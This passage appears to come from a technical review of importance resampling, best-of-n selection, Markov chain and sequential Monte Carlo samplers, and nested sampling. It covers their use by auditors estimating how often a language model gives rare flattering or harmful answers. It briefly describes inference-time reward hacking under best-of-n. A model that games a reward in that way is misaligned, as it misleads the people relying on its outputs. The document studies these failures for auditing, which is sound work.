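| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 64.5% | 28.4% | 7.1% | 0.0005 |
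| Target | | 64.5% | 28.4% | 7.2% | 0 |

The harmful share is too low at every pool size because a pool without a harmful answer cannot return one. With ten candidates, 99% of pools contain none. In the remaining 1%, the harmful answer carries most of the pool's weight and the sampler picks it nine times out of ten, but even picking it every time would not make up for the pools without one.

The ordinary and flattering shares are nearly right with only 100 candidates, while the harmful share is still 40% too low. A simple bound explains the difference. The average of 1/(w(x) + S) is at least one over the average of w(x) + S, by Jensen's inequality, and this turns the exact formula into

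P_n(x) ≥ π(x) / (1 + (w(x)/Z − 1)/n).

The result therefore depends on the size of the pool relative to w(x)/Z, the factor by which weighting raises the output's probability. This factor is 2.9 for flattering answers and 72 for harmful ones. For pools of 10, 100 and 1,000, the bound gives harmful shares of 0.89%, 4.2% and 6.7%, very close to the exact values. If harmful answers had a base probability of one in a million but still made up 7.2% of the target, the factor would be about 72,000, and a pool of 1,000 would return a harmful answer only 0.1% of the time.

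### Fresh pools and shared pools

An auditor who wants 1,000 outputs can draw a fresh pool for each one. The outputs are then independent, so the usual error bars apply, although they describe P_n rather than the target. With pools of 1,000, this takes a million draws from the base model, whereas rejection sampling with the correct maximum needs about 71,600 to produce an exact sample of the same size.

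If the auditor splits those 71,600 draws into 1,000 pools of about 72 candidates each, the harmful share is only 3.7%, about half of what it should be. Both methods draw the same number of harmful answers, but rejection sampling keeps all of them, while SIR often picks something else from a pool that contains one. Rejection sampling is therefore better when the largest weight is known. SIR is useful when it is unknown, but it can still miss rare outputs.

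The option that takes less computation is to draw one pool of 1,000 candidates and pick from it 1,000 times, putting each candidate back afterwards. Each pick still has the distribution P_n, so the harmful share averages 6.7% as before. However, the picks are no longer independent, because they all depend on the same pool. In 37% of cases the pool has no harmful answer, so the sample has none either. A pool with one harmful answer typically yields about 72 copies of it.

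The standard error on the share of harmful answers is about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 1,000 independent draws, so the 1,000 transcripts estimate that share about as precisely as 16 independent draws would. An auditor who reads them also sees the same harmful answer 72 times and learns nothing about other harmful answers.

Deleting duplicates from the sample largely undoes the reweighting, because the number of copies of an answer reflects its weight. From a pool with 900 ordinary answers, 99 flattering ones and one harmful one, 1,000 picks include about 555 different transcripts, made up of 460 ordinary, 93 flattering and one harmful. An auditor who deleted the duplicates would find a harmful share of 0.18%. Picking without putting candidates back causes the same problem, because a pool with one harmful answer can then contribute at most one to the sample.

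Descriptions of these methods don't always make the version clear. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes the difference in an appendix. Its own method picks once from each set of candidates, while a related method for step-by-step reasoning picks n times, with replacement, and continues from all n picks.

### Reweighted image generators

Grover and colleagues used SIR to define an importance resampled generative model, which combines an image generator with a weight for each image. They wanted the weighted images to follow the distribution of real photographs. The ideal weight is the unknown density ratio between real and generated images.

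They estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell real images from generated ones. Suppose the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an image x probability c(x) of being real. A perfect classifier would have c(x) = real(x)/(real(x) + g(x)), where real(x) is the probability of x among real photographs. The ratio c(x)/(1 − c(x)) is then real(x)/g(x). An image with c(x) = 0.8 gets weight 4, and one with c(x) = 0.2 gets weight 0.25. If the numbers of real and generated images are unequal, a constant factor corrects the ratio.

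The researchers tested the weights on two generators trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. PixelCNN++ builds an image one pixel at a time, while SNGAN is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. They drew 10,000 images from each generator and computed three common quality scores, all based on features from an image-recognition network. For comparison, they computed the same scores for real photographs.

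| Images | Inception score (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Kernel distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.09 | 5.20 | 0.008 |
| PixelCNN++, unweighted | 5.16 | 58.70 | 0.196 |
| PixelCNN++, weighted | 6.68 | 55.83 | 0.126 |
| SNGAN, unweighted | 8.33 | 20.40 | 0.094 |
| SNGAN, weighted | 8.57 | 17.29 | 0.073 |

Weighting improved every score. Grover and colleagues report average bias reductions of 23.35% for PixelCNN++ and 13.48% for SNGAN, but these figures are relative changes in the scores themselves. Weighting closed between 5% and 37% of the gap in scores between generated and real images, depending on the generator and the score. The researchers note that the remaining gaps are too large to be statistical noise, so the weights reduce the bias without eliminating it.

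These results provide little evidence about an unweighted sample, because the scores are self-normalised weighted averages over all 10,000 images. Grover and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the output of SIR would also fit the real photographs better. For a simple average, such as the share of images that show a dog, this inference is sound if each pick comes from a fresh pool of 10,000, since such a pick has the same expected value as the weighted average. However, generating 10,000 images to keep one is impractical. The experiment tested neither a pool of 10, where the picks would follow a distribution much closer to the unweighted generator's, nor many picks from a single pool, which would include duplicates.

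In a separate experiment with handwritten characters, the classifier mostly gave low weights to poor images, but it also ranked some reasonable characters last, possibly because of artefacts such as a tiny disconnected speck. Resampling would make such images rare for a reason unrelated to what they depict. Generated images often contain artefacts that make the classifier very confident, which also makes the weights more uneven. Grover and colleagues suggest evening out the weights by raising them to a power below one or setting a minimum weight, but both methods also change the target.

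### Soft best-of-n is the same algorithm

Soft best-of-n is SIR applied to a language model's answers with the reward weight e^{r/β}, so its target is the reward-tilted distribution. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, describe the selection step as importance resampling.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the error of a single pick. Substituting the lower bound on P_n into the definition of the KL divergence gives

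KL(π‖P_n) ≤ Σ π(x) log(1 + (w(x)/Z − 1)/n).

The logarithm is concave, so moving the average inside it can only increase the result. The average of w(x)/Z under the target is E[w²]/Z², which equals 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Hence

KL(π‖P_n) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n).

This direction suits rare behaviours. In the running example, CV² is 5.41, so the bound is 0.43 for 10 candidates, 0.053 for 100 and 0.0054 for 1,000. The true divergences are 0.093, 0.0087 and 0.00015 respectively.

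To use the bound, an auditor has to know how much the weights vary, and a pilot run can badly underestimate that. If a pilot run of 500 answers contained no harmful ones, the auditor would estimate CV² at about 0.48 and conclude that the divergence with 100 candidates is at most 0.0048, when the true value is almost twice as large.

The paper also gives a bound that needs no pilot. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. This is useful only at high temperatures. At a temperature of 0.05, the numerator is about 121 million, so the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only with over a billion candidates.

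Long outputs cause a similar problem. Suppose an answer's weight is the product of independent factors, one for each of its m parts, and each factor has a CV² of 0.5. Then 1 + CV² for the whole answer is 1.5^m, which exceeds 600 million for 50 parts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* likewise concludes that when rewards add up over independent parts, picking among whole answers takes exponentially more candidates than picking part by part.

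A better proposal reduces the number of candidates needed, as in rejection sampling. With the special prompt that makes harmful answers ten times as common, a pool of 100 returns a harmful answer 6.8% of the time, about as often as a pool of 1,000 from the base model. Rowan and Khisti study a proposal that takes less compute, a small draft model that suggests reasoning steps for a larger one. Each weight then includes the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and even a very large pool will not contain outputs that the draft model never produces.

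To guard against this, Rowan and Khisti mix candidates from several draft models and divide by the average probability under all of them, a rule called the balance heuristic. An output then needs to be possible under at least one of the draft models. They prove that this rule minimises their upper bound on the KL divergence when each draft model contributes equally many candidates, but stress that it need not minimise the divergence itself.

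### How quickly the error shrinks

In its May 2025 version, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also claims, as a theorem, that the total variation distance between the selected sample's distribution and the target is at least a constant divided by √n. Getting ten times closer to the target would then take a hundred times as many candidates. The theorem is wrong, because it contradicts an older result that is correct.

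Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, mainly study a version of SIR that carries each pick over into the next pool, which makes the picks a Markov chain. They start from a standard result that, for a function with values between −1 and 1, the expected self-normalised weighted average differs from the function's true mean by at most 12κ/n, where κ = E[w²]/Z² = 1 + CV². Given the pool, SIR picks each candidate with probability equal to its normalised weight, so the function's expected value at a single pick equals the expected weighted average. The total variation distance between the pick's distribution and the target is half the largest gap for such functions, so it is at most 6κ/n, which shrinks faster than 1/√n as n grows.

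The paper's own formula leads to the same conclusion with a better constant. By the lower bound on P_n, an output can lose probability only if its weight is above average, and it loses at most π(x) · w(x)/(nZ). Summing over all outputs gives a total variation distance of at most κ/n, or 6.4/n in the running example. The exact distances in the table above are consistent with the 1/n bound. They fall by a factor of about 9.5 between pools of 1,000 and 10,000, compared with 3.2 under a 1/√n law.

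The mistake is in the last steps of the theorem's proof, which replace a term of the form 1/(1 − δ + c), where c is much smaller than δ, with 1 − δ/2. The original term is slightly above one and its replacement is slightly below one, so the inequality goes the wrong way.

The paper uses the theorem to argue that the KL divergence cannot generally fall faster than 1/n. It supports this with a two-outcome example, but the approximate probabilities in that example sum to 1 − CV²/n instead of 1, and this error is as large as the effect the example is meant to show. For any fixed, finite set of weights, the relative difference between P_n(x) and π(x) is of order 1/n. Because both distributions sum to 1, the first-order terms of the KL divergence cancel, leaving a divergence of order 1/n². The upper bound log(1 + CV²/n) still holds, but it becomes looser as the pool grows.

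This helps an auditor only once the pool is large enough. Doubling the pool roughly halves the error for output x when n is well above w(x)/Z. When n is well below w(x)/Z, doubling the pool roughly doubles x's share, but most of its weighted share is still missing.

### Ordinary best-of-n takes the maximum

Ordinary best-of-n also draws n answers, but it always returns the one with the highest reward. It is equivalent to soft best-of-n with a selection temperature of zero. It is popular because it is simple and often improves answers considerably. It uses only the order of the rewards, so changing a harmful answer's weight from 5 to 5 million doesn't affect the results if the order stays the same.

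In the running example, best-of-n selection returns a harmful answer if any of the n candidates is harmful, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n. It returns an ordinary answer only if all n candidates are ordinary, which has probability 0.9^n. Otherwise it returns a flattering answer, with probability 0.999^n − 0.9^n.

| Candidates | Ordinary | Flattering | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | 34.0% | 0.40% |
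| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Target | 64.5% | 28.4% | 7.2% |

No number of candidates reproduces the target distribution. Four candidates come closest, with a total variation distance of 0.068, but the share of harmful answers is then 18 times too small. About 74 candidates give the right harmful share, but ordinary answers have almost disappeared by then. As the pool grows, the harmful share levels off at 7.2% with soft best-of-n but continues towards 100% with ordinary best-of-n.

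Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this effect to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the answer with the highest reward out of many often has a higher reward than its true quality merits. They prove that, under certain conditions on the reward distribution, the true quality of best-of-n answers changes direction at most once as n grows. When quality first rises and then falls, a developer can look for the best n. With soft best-of-n, the developer can also adjust the temperature to weaken the preference for high-reward answers.

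A well-known formula describes how far best-of-n moves from the base model:

KL(best-of-n‖base) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact when rewards are continuous and no two answers tie. Let u be the fraction of base-model answers with a lower reward than a given answer. For a random answer from the base model, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u under this density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reports that earlier work treated the formula as an equality in general, until later proofs showed that it is only an upper bound. In the running example, the formula gives 3.62 for 100 candidates, but the true divergence is 2.44 because some answers tie.

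However, the formula measures distance from the base model, and a sampler at the right distance from it can still be far from the target. Rowan and Khisti note that the bound on soft best-of-n's distance from the tilted distribution has no equivalent for ordinary best-of-n.

Matching the target's average reward is not enough either. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) adapts a result on how many candidates best-of-n needs to do nearly as well as a chosen comparison model. The number is M · log(1/ε), where M is the smallest factor by which the base model's probabilities can be multiplied to cover all but a fraction ε of the comparison model's. With the target as the comparison model and ε = 0.01, the running example needs about 284 candidates. The average reward is then nearly as high as the target's, or higher, but 75% of the answers are flattering, 25% are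 harmful and almost none are ordinary.

### When best-of-n comes close to the tilted distribution

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when best-of-n and the tilted distribution coincide exactly. The quantile argument helps explain their condition. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by n·u^(n−1), while tilting multiplies it by w/Z. The two agree only if the weight is proportional to u^(n−1), which means the reward is a constant plus (n − 1)β log u. The probability of a reward below some level must then rise exponentially with that level, up to a maximum reward.

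This condition rules out a rare answer with an extreme weight. Since u is at most one, w/Z cannot exceed n, and it must rise smoothly through the lower quantiles. The running example violates the condition badly, because harmful answers have a w/Z of 72, the flattering answers just below them have 2.9, and no answers have values in between.

Exact agreement is possible only for continuous rewards, but a language model has a finite number of possible answers of any given length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar therefore also consider d equally likely answers whose rewards follow the ideal logarithmic curve. With n ≥ 4 candidates, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted distribution is then about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which is tiny for large d, so having finitely many answers does little harm when the rewards follow this curve. The result does not cover rewards with a different shape.

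A more general theorem covers long outputs. It assumes that each token (a word or piece of a word) depends only on a limited stretch of preceding text, and that the total reward is a sum of local rewards. If the number of candidates n grows exponentially with the output length m, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. An earlier paper proved this for independent tokens.

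The theorem is much weaker than it may sound because it divides the divergence by m. A total divergence that grows like the square root of the length satisfies it, even though the two distributions then become easier to tell apart as the length grows. The divergence also averages over best-of-n outputs rather than over the target, so it can stay small even when best-of-n misses a rare behaviour almost entirely. The theorem therefore doesn't justify an auditor in reading best-of-n transcripts as if they came from the tilted distribution. They are the right transcripts to read when the deployed system itself serves best-of-n outputs.

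Khalaf and colleagues get closer to the tilted distribution by making the number of candidates random. Their method, best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the best. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the reward of the returned answer has density (μx + 1)e^(μ(x−1)), which is close to an exponential curve. In a numerical comparison with the tilted distribution that has the same average reward, the two distributions' KL divergences from the base model differed by at most 0.007. Because the average rewards match, this difference equals the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson from the tilted distribution. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most about six percentage points.

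Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, since one can replace each reward by its quantile. This keeps the order of the answers but changes the target. In the running example, harmful answers are the top 0.1% and flattering answers the next 9.9%, so their quantiles are very close together. A tilt that is exponential in the quantile can make harmful answers 72 times as common only if it is so strong that ordinary answers fall below 0.1% of the total. Harmful answers make up 7.2% of the original target in this example because of how far their rewards exceed the others, and replacing rewards by quantiles discards that information.

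## Markov chains and sequential samplers, whose draws are correlated

SIR and best-of-n selection need a fresh pool for every independent output. A Markov chain sampler keeps a single current output and at each step either replaces it or repeats it. Sequential Monte Carlo works on many partial outputs, copying the promising ones and dropping others. Neither method requires the largest weight, and both approach the target as computation increases. However, their outputs are correlated. In the running example, 1,000 steps of a Markov chain give about as much information about harmful answers as seven independent draws from the target.

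### Metropolis-Hastings with whole outputs

The most common Markov chain method is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953 and took its general form in 1970. For a reweighted model, the simplest version proposes a complete new output at each step:

1. Draw a new output x′ from the proposal g.
2. Move to x′ with probability min(1, w(x′)/w(x)), where x is the current output. Otherwise stay at x.
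3. Record the current output, even if it is the same as before.

To see that the target is the right long-run distribution, suppose the chain has already reached it. The probability of being at x and then moving to x′ is

π(x) · g(x′) · min(1, w(x′)/w(x)) = g(x) · g(x′) · min(w(x), w(x′)) / Z.

Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the distribution stays at the target.

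In the running example, the chain always accepts a harmful answer, so it enters the harmful group about once in 1,000 steps. Once there, it accepts an ordinary answer with probability 1% and a flattering one with probability 4%. It therefore leaves with probability 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.099 · 0.04, or 1.3%, per step and stays for about 77 steps on average. This gives the correct long-run share of 7.2%, but in 93% of visits the chain just repeats a single harmful answer.

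The correlation between "harmful now" and "harmful k steps later" is (1 − Z/100)^k, or 0.986^k. Summing these correlations in both directions gives the autocorrelation time, which is the number of steps equivalent to one independent draw. It is 2 · 100/Z − 1, or about 142 steps, so each step is equivalent to 0.7% of an independent draw. Rejection sampling with the correct maximum is about twice as efficient, turning 1.4% of its draws into independent outputs, but the chain doesn't require the auditor to guess the maximum.

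An auditor who wants independent outputs can run a separate chain for each one and keep only the final state. With 72 draws per chain, 4.6% of the final answers are harmful, compared with 3.7% for SIR with pools of 72. With 1,000 draws, the chain's error is negligible, while SIR's harmful share is still too low, at 6.7%. The chain's error shrinks exponentially with the number of draws n, while SIR's shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

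It is hard to know when to stop the chain. For this kind of chain, Eikema and colleagues quote a bound of 2(1 − Z/M)^n on the total variation distance from the target after n steps. In the running example, the bound falls below 0.01 after 377 steps. But computing it requires the maximum M, and anyone who knows M can use rejection sampling instead. Without M, the chain provides no estimate of its distance from the target.

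### Thinning

Thinning keeps only every k-th step of a chain. In the running example, the correlation for harmful answers falls below 0.05 after about 213 steps. A thinned sample of 1,000 transcripts then takes 213,000 steps, three times as many draws as rejection sampling needs.

Thinning makes the sample easier to read but discards information. For estimating the harmful share, the 213,000 steps give about the same precision as 1,500 independent draws, and the 1,000 transcripts kept after thinning give about the same precision as 900. Someone who only wants the estimate should therefore use every step, but thinning is useful for reading transcripts because each harmful answer otherwise appears about 72 times in a row.

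Thinning cannot reveal a region that the chain has never visited. A chain of 500 draws, like the earlier pilot run, misses harmful answers 61% of the time. When it does, its record contains only ordinary and flattering answers, with an autocorrelation time of about five steps. An auditor would reasonably conclude from this record that keeping every eighth step is enough, when the correct interval is every 213th step.

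Eikema and colleagues ran such chains on their biographies, which should all be about scientists and half about women. They compared a chain that proposes whole outputs from their trained model with one that inserts, deletes or replaces one token at a time, using the language model BERT to suggest new tokens. They discarded the first 1,000 steps of each continuous chain.

| Chain | Kept | About scientists | About women | Distinct outputs |
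|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole outputs | every 10th step | 100% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| Whole outputs | every 1,000th step | 99.9% | 51.5% | 94.9% |
| Whole outputs, restarted | last of 1,000 steps | 99.8% | 48.8% | 100% |
| Small edits | every 10th step | 32.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| Small edits | every 1,000th step | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Small edits, restarted | last of 1,000 steps | 68.2% | 26.6% | 100% |

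The fifth row shows most clearly how thinning can fail. Its share of 0.1% means that a million steps of small edits left only one distinct biography in the sample of 1,000. Restarting the chain removes the duplicates, but the restarted edits end with nearly the same shares as the trained model they started from, because 1,000 small edits barely changed the distribution. An auditor who checked only for duplicates would prefer the row for the restarted chain to the second row, which is much closer to the target.

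### Regenerating from a random token onwards

Proposing a whole new output discards everything about the current one, while small edits may never get far from it. Transition path sampling, a method from computational chemistry, is a compromise that suits language models. It picks a random position in the current text, keeps everything before it and has the base model regenerate the rest.

Write the old text as a followed by b, and the new one as a followed by b′. The general Metropolis-Hastings rule compares the target probabilities of the two texts, each multiplied by the probability of proposing the other text from it. The base model's probabilities for a, b and b′ all cancel, and the chain accepts the new text with probability

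min(1, [w(new)/w(old)] · [length(old)/length(new)]).

The length ratio corrects for the choice of position and is one if all texts have the same length.

Suppose that in the running example 2% of all answers begin with a particular token, and that these include all the harmful answers. After this token, the base model writes a harmful answer 5% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise. A chain that has found one harmful answer will therefore find another about every 20 steps, compared with every 1,000 steps when it proposes whole outputs. The auditor can then read several different harmful answers from one visit. However, the first token of a 100-token answer changes in only about 1% of steps, so the chain takes several thousand steps to find the harmful group.

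Power sampling of language models uses the same approach. Its target is the base model's probability raised to a power above one, which favours texts that are already likely under the model. Karan and Du used it in 2025 to improve reasoning without further training.

### Rare completions of a children's story

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used transition path sampling to study TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. They asked how often it writes something very hard to read. All completions had 100 tokens and continued the same prompt, which begins a story about a rhinoceros in a forest. The measure of difficulty was the automated readability index:

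4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43.

An index of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. The researchers capped the index at 15 because extremely high values made the chains reject almost every proposal. A second experiment used the logarithm of the completion's probability under the model as the measure. Exponential tilting by this quantity raises the model's probabilities to a power, so one direction of this experiment is power sampling.

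For comparison, the researchers drew 4.2 million completions directly from the model. They then ran chains on tilted versions of it, with weights e^(−λφ), where φ is the measure and λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. Each chain ran for 40,000 steps at each of ten increasingly strong tilts in one direction. Each stage started where the previous one ended, so the chain reached the extreme distributions gradually. A step regenerated 50 tokens on average, and the whole procedure used about as many tokens as direct sampling.

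To recover probabilities under the original model, Dorman and colleagues combined all the tilted samples with 200,000 direct ones. The method, known as the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, treats the combined sample as if it came from a mixture of the tilted distributions. If N_k of the N completions come from tilt λ_k, a completion with measure φ gets the weight

1 / Σ_k (N_k/N) · e^(−λ_k φ)/Z_k.

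This is the balance heuristic from the previous section, applied to tilts instead of draft models. The constants Z_k are unknown, but each is an average that can be estimated with the same weights, so a program adjusts them until all the equations hold.

In the running example, combining 1,000 direct draws with 1,000 independent draws from the target gives about 73 harmful answers. A harmful answer has a probability of 0.1% under the base distribution and 3.63% on average across the two distributions, so each one gets a weight of 0.0275. The estimated base rate is 73 · 0.0275/2,000, or 0.1%, based on about 73 harmful answers instead of one.

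The combination works only if neighbouring tilts overlap, meaning each often produces completions typical of the next. Dorman and colleagues required an overlap of at least 0.03, and all neighbouring pairs met this threshold. A weight that takes only a few values can make such overlap impossible, because the distribution cannot shift gradually. For a yes-or-no property such as "unsafe", they recommend tilting towards a smoother substitute, for example the number of suspicious words.

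### How far to trust the estimates

Dorman and colleagues plot their estimates as histograms of the two measures. Direct sampling left many bins in the tails empty, but the combined estimates cover them and reach densities orders of magnitude lower. Readability scores from direct sampling stayed within the range of the training data, while those from the tilted chains went well past it. The method also worked on four other prompts, although for one of them direct sampling reached further into the lower tail.

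The researchers computed 96% confidence intervals by resampling whole chains rather than single completions, which preserves the correlation within each chain, and repeating the full analysis on 100 such resamples. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from direct sampling.

The researchers also compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from the first half of each stage. The difference was small in most bins, but in some tail bins it was nearly as large as the estimate itself. They conclude that the tail probabilities may still change substantially but are likely of the right order of magnitude. Because the difference was often comparable to the half-width of the confidence interval, they recommend longer chains over more chains. More chains of the same length would narrow the intervals around estimates that are still drifting.

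They checked convergence with the Gelman-Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and approaches one when the chains agree. They discarded all samples from any tilt with a value of 1.1 or more. When a behaviour is rare, this rule can discard the only evidence of it. Suppose an auditor runs four whole-output chains of 500 draws each in the running example. There is a 14% chance that none contains a harmful answer, in which case the chains agree and pass the check. If only one chain reaches a harmful answer and stays there for the usual 77 steps, the statistic for the harmful share is about 1.18, so the rule would discard the samples. An auditor should run the chains for longer instead.

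Under strong tilts towards difficult text, the chains in the study often got stuck on highly repetitive completions. In one completion, the rhinoceros has a friend whose name turns into dozens of repetitions of "ru". The model gives such text a surprisingly high probability, although nothing like it occurs in the training data. Direct sampling would have missed this behaviour of the model. But a chain stuck on one repetitive text gives an auditor little information about how varied the rare completions are.

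Dorman and colleagues suggest letting chains at different tilts swap their current texts, so that a stuck chain can escape through a weaker tilt. They also note that their basic method needs only completions, not access to the model's weights. For a commercial model, the method still requires an interface that continues a partly written answer.

### Sequential Monte Carlo for text

Long answers make the weights of whole outputs extremely uneven. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem by weighting and selecting text while it is still being written. It uses a look-ahead function ψ, which scores how promising a partial output is. With the base model as the proposal, the algorithm starts K empty outputs and repeats three steps:

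1. Extend each partial output by one token from the base model.
2. Give it the weight ψ(extended text)/ψ(previous text).
3. Draw K partial outputs from the current K, with replacement and with probability proportional to these weights.

At the last token, the true weight w replaces ψ in the numerator. If the proposal is another model, each step's weight also includes the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the new token.

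The successive ratios along any one output multiply to w, because every intermediate ψ cancels. The look-ahead function ψ therefore affects only the algorithm's efficiency, provided that it is positive wherever a partial output could still lead to a positive weight. If ψ is zero there, selection permanently removes the partial output. Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z for any valid ψ.

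In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call ψ a twist function and train a neural network to compute it. The ideal twist for a partial output is the average final weight of the completions the base model would write from it. With this twist, the partial outputs at every step have the same distribution as the beginnings of target outputs.

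After the opening that the harmful answers share, 5% of completions have weight 100 and the rest have weight 1, so the ideal twist is 5.95, compared with 1.30 after any other opening. Selection then raises the share of partial outputs with this opening from 2% to 8.5%. With 1,000 partial outputs, about 85 continue from it and about four become harmful answers, compared with one without selection. The chance of finding no harmful answers falls from 37% to about 2%.

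A bad twist is worse than no twist. If the network gives this opening a value of 0.1, fewer than two of the 1,000 partial outputs both have this opening and survive. More than nine runs in ten then contain no harmful answer, and the estimate of Z from those runs is about 1.30, below the correct value of 1.396. A rare run with a harmful answer gives an estimate of about 2.6. The average over all runs is still right, but an auditor with five runs would probably see five estimates of about 1.30.

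Zhao and colleagues chose a training method that should make such mistakes less likely. For each length of partial output, it minimises KL(target‖twisted distribution), the direction that penalises missing something the target produces. Training raises the twist on the beginnings of target samples and lowers it on partial outputs that are currently likely under the twisted model. The target samples can come from rejection sampling where feasible, or otherwise from weighted outputs. The choice of KL direction alone does not protect against missing a behaviour, because the network cannot learn from target samples that don't contain it.

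The network can also improve the proposal. Multiplying the base model's probability for each possible next token by the twist, then rescaling, gives the proposal whose weights vary least at that step. Zhao and colleagues also derive bounds on log Z that can be used to evaluate fine-tuned models, although the upper bound requires an exact sample from the target.

### Outputs with a common ancestor

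Selection copies partial outputs, and each copy then continues separately. Two final outputs may therefore have an identical first paragraph and differ only at the end. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, note that this shared history makes the outputs no longer independent and reduces their diversity.

The earlier example was an answer with 50 independent parts, each with a CV² of 0.5. If the sampler selects after each part, 1,000 partial outputs estimate Z with a relative standard error of about 16%. Without selection, the same precision would take around 25 billion complete answers. But the final 1,000 outputs descend from only about 26 different first parts. If a behaviour depends on how an answer begins, the auditor has seen roughly 26 distinct cases of it, some of them many times.

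Xefteri and colleagues reduce the copying by selecting only when Kish's effective sample size, calculated from the current weights, falls below a quarter of the number of partial outputs. They had language models write sentences with a prescribed grammatical structure and scored the results from 0 to 100. With GPT-2 large and 20 partial outputs, sequential Monte Carlo raised the score from 12 to 28. A proposal that used the required parts of speech raised it to about 93 with six partial outputs, but the sentences became more repetitive. When the prompt contained five examples, selection did slightly worse than weighting complete sentences.

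Kish's formula does not detect shared ancestry. Selection makes all the weights equal, so the formula gives an effective sample size of K immediately afterwards, even if all K partial outputs are copies of one text. An auditor should therefore also record which partial output each copy came from and count the distinct ancestors at several points in the text. This count measures how much of the sample is copied, but it does not identify what selection removed before the text was finished.

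To avoid the copying, the auditor can run the whole algorithm independently for each transcript and pick one final output by weight. With 1,000 partial outputs per run, 1,000 transcripts then require generating a million answers. Smaller runs take less computation, but as with small pools in SIR, each pick is then further from the target. Estimating a rate takes less computation with a few large runs. The auditor can keep all the outputs, weight each run in proportion to its estimate of Z, and calculate the error bars from the differences between runs.

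### Nested sampling and its several sets of weights

Nested sampling adds a different complication, because its weights are uncertain. It starts by drawing a fixed number of "live" points from a simple distribution. At each step, it removes the live point where the function that reweights this distribution is lowest, and replaces it with a new point where the function is higher. The live points gradually concentrate where the function is highest, and the removed points become the weighted sample.

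With n live points, each removal shrinks the remaining volume (the starting probability of the region that is left) by a fraction of about 1/n. The weight of a removed point is its function value times the volume lost at that step. Nobody observes these volumes directly, but after j removals the logarithm of the remaining volume is about −j/n, with a standard error of √j/n. A program can draw many plausible sequences of volumes for the same run. Each sequence gives a complete and equally valid set of weights, which physicists call a weight history.

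In *Exploring phase space with Nested Sampling*, Yallup, Janßen and colleagues (2022) applied nested sampling to collisions that produce three, four or five gluons. They point out that unweighting accepts different events for each weight history, so one weighted run leads to several different unweighted samples. Carrying the full uncertainty forward would mean storing one unweighted sample per history. They unweighted their own events using the average weight of each point, and they warn that the usual error bars are then too small.

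How much this matters depends on the quantity. The uncertainty from the weights was about five times the ordinary sampling error for the total rate of three-gluon events, but ordinary sampling error was larger for narrow histogram bins. Merging ten runs reduced the total uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.15, on a value of about 25.

The unweighting step was efficient, keeping around 40% of the weighted events. However, nested sampling finds new points with short Markov chains and discards most of their steps to reduce correlation, so only about 1% of all function evaluations led to an unweighted event. A sampler built on detailed knowledge of gluon physics achieved about 3%. VEGAS, a standard adaptive method that started without such knowledge, fell from 2% for three gluons to 0.1% for five, while nested sampling stayed at about 1%.

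In the running example, suppose a run with 100 live points ranks answers by weight, breaks ties at random and reaches the harmful answers. It does so after about 690 removals, when the logarithm of the volume has a standard error of 0.26. Weight histories one standard error on either side of the average give harmful shares of about 5.7% and 9.0%. An auditor who unweighted with only one of these histories would not see this spread.

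The histories also cover only the regions the run has found. Yallup and colleagues advise starting with around ten points near each peak of the function, since the short chains may not cross from one peak to another. If the harmful answers form such a peak, with a base probability of 0.1%, following this advice takes about 10,000 live points. A run with 100 would usually start with none near that peak, and all its weight histories could then give a harmful share of zero.

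## Models trained to produce the weighted distribution directly

All the samplers so far need extra computation for every output. A developer can instead do that computation once, by training a neural network to produce the target distribution directly. Each later draw then takes little compute, and the draws are independent and equally weighted. However, the trained network never matches the target perfectly, and drawing more outputs doesn't reduce the error.

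### The unweighting GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two competing networks. A generator turns random numbers into outputs, and a discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that an output x came from the training data instead of the generator. The generator learns to produce outputs with a high D(x). Backes and colleagues adapted this method to weighted collision events by putting the weights into the discriminator's loss:

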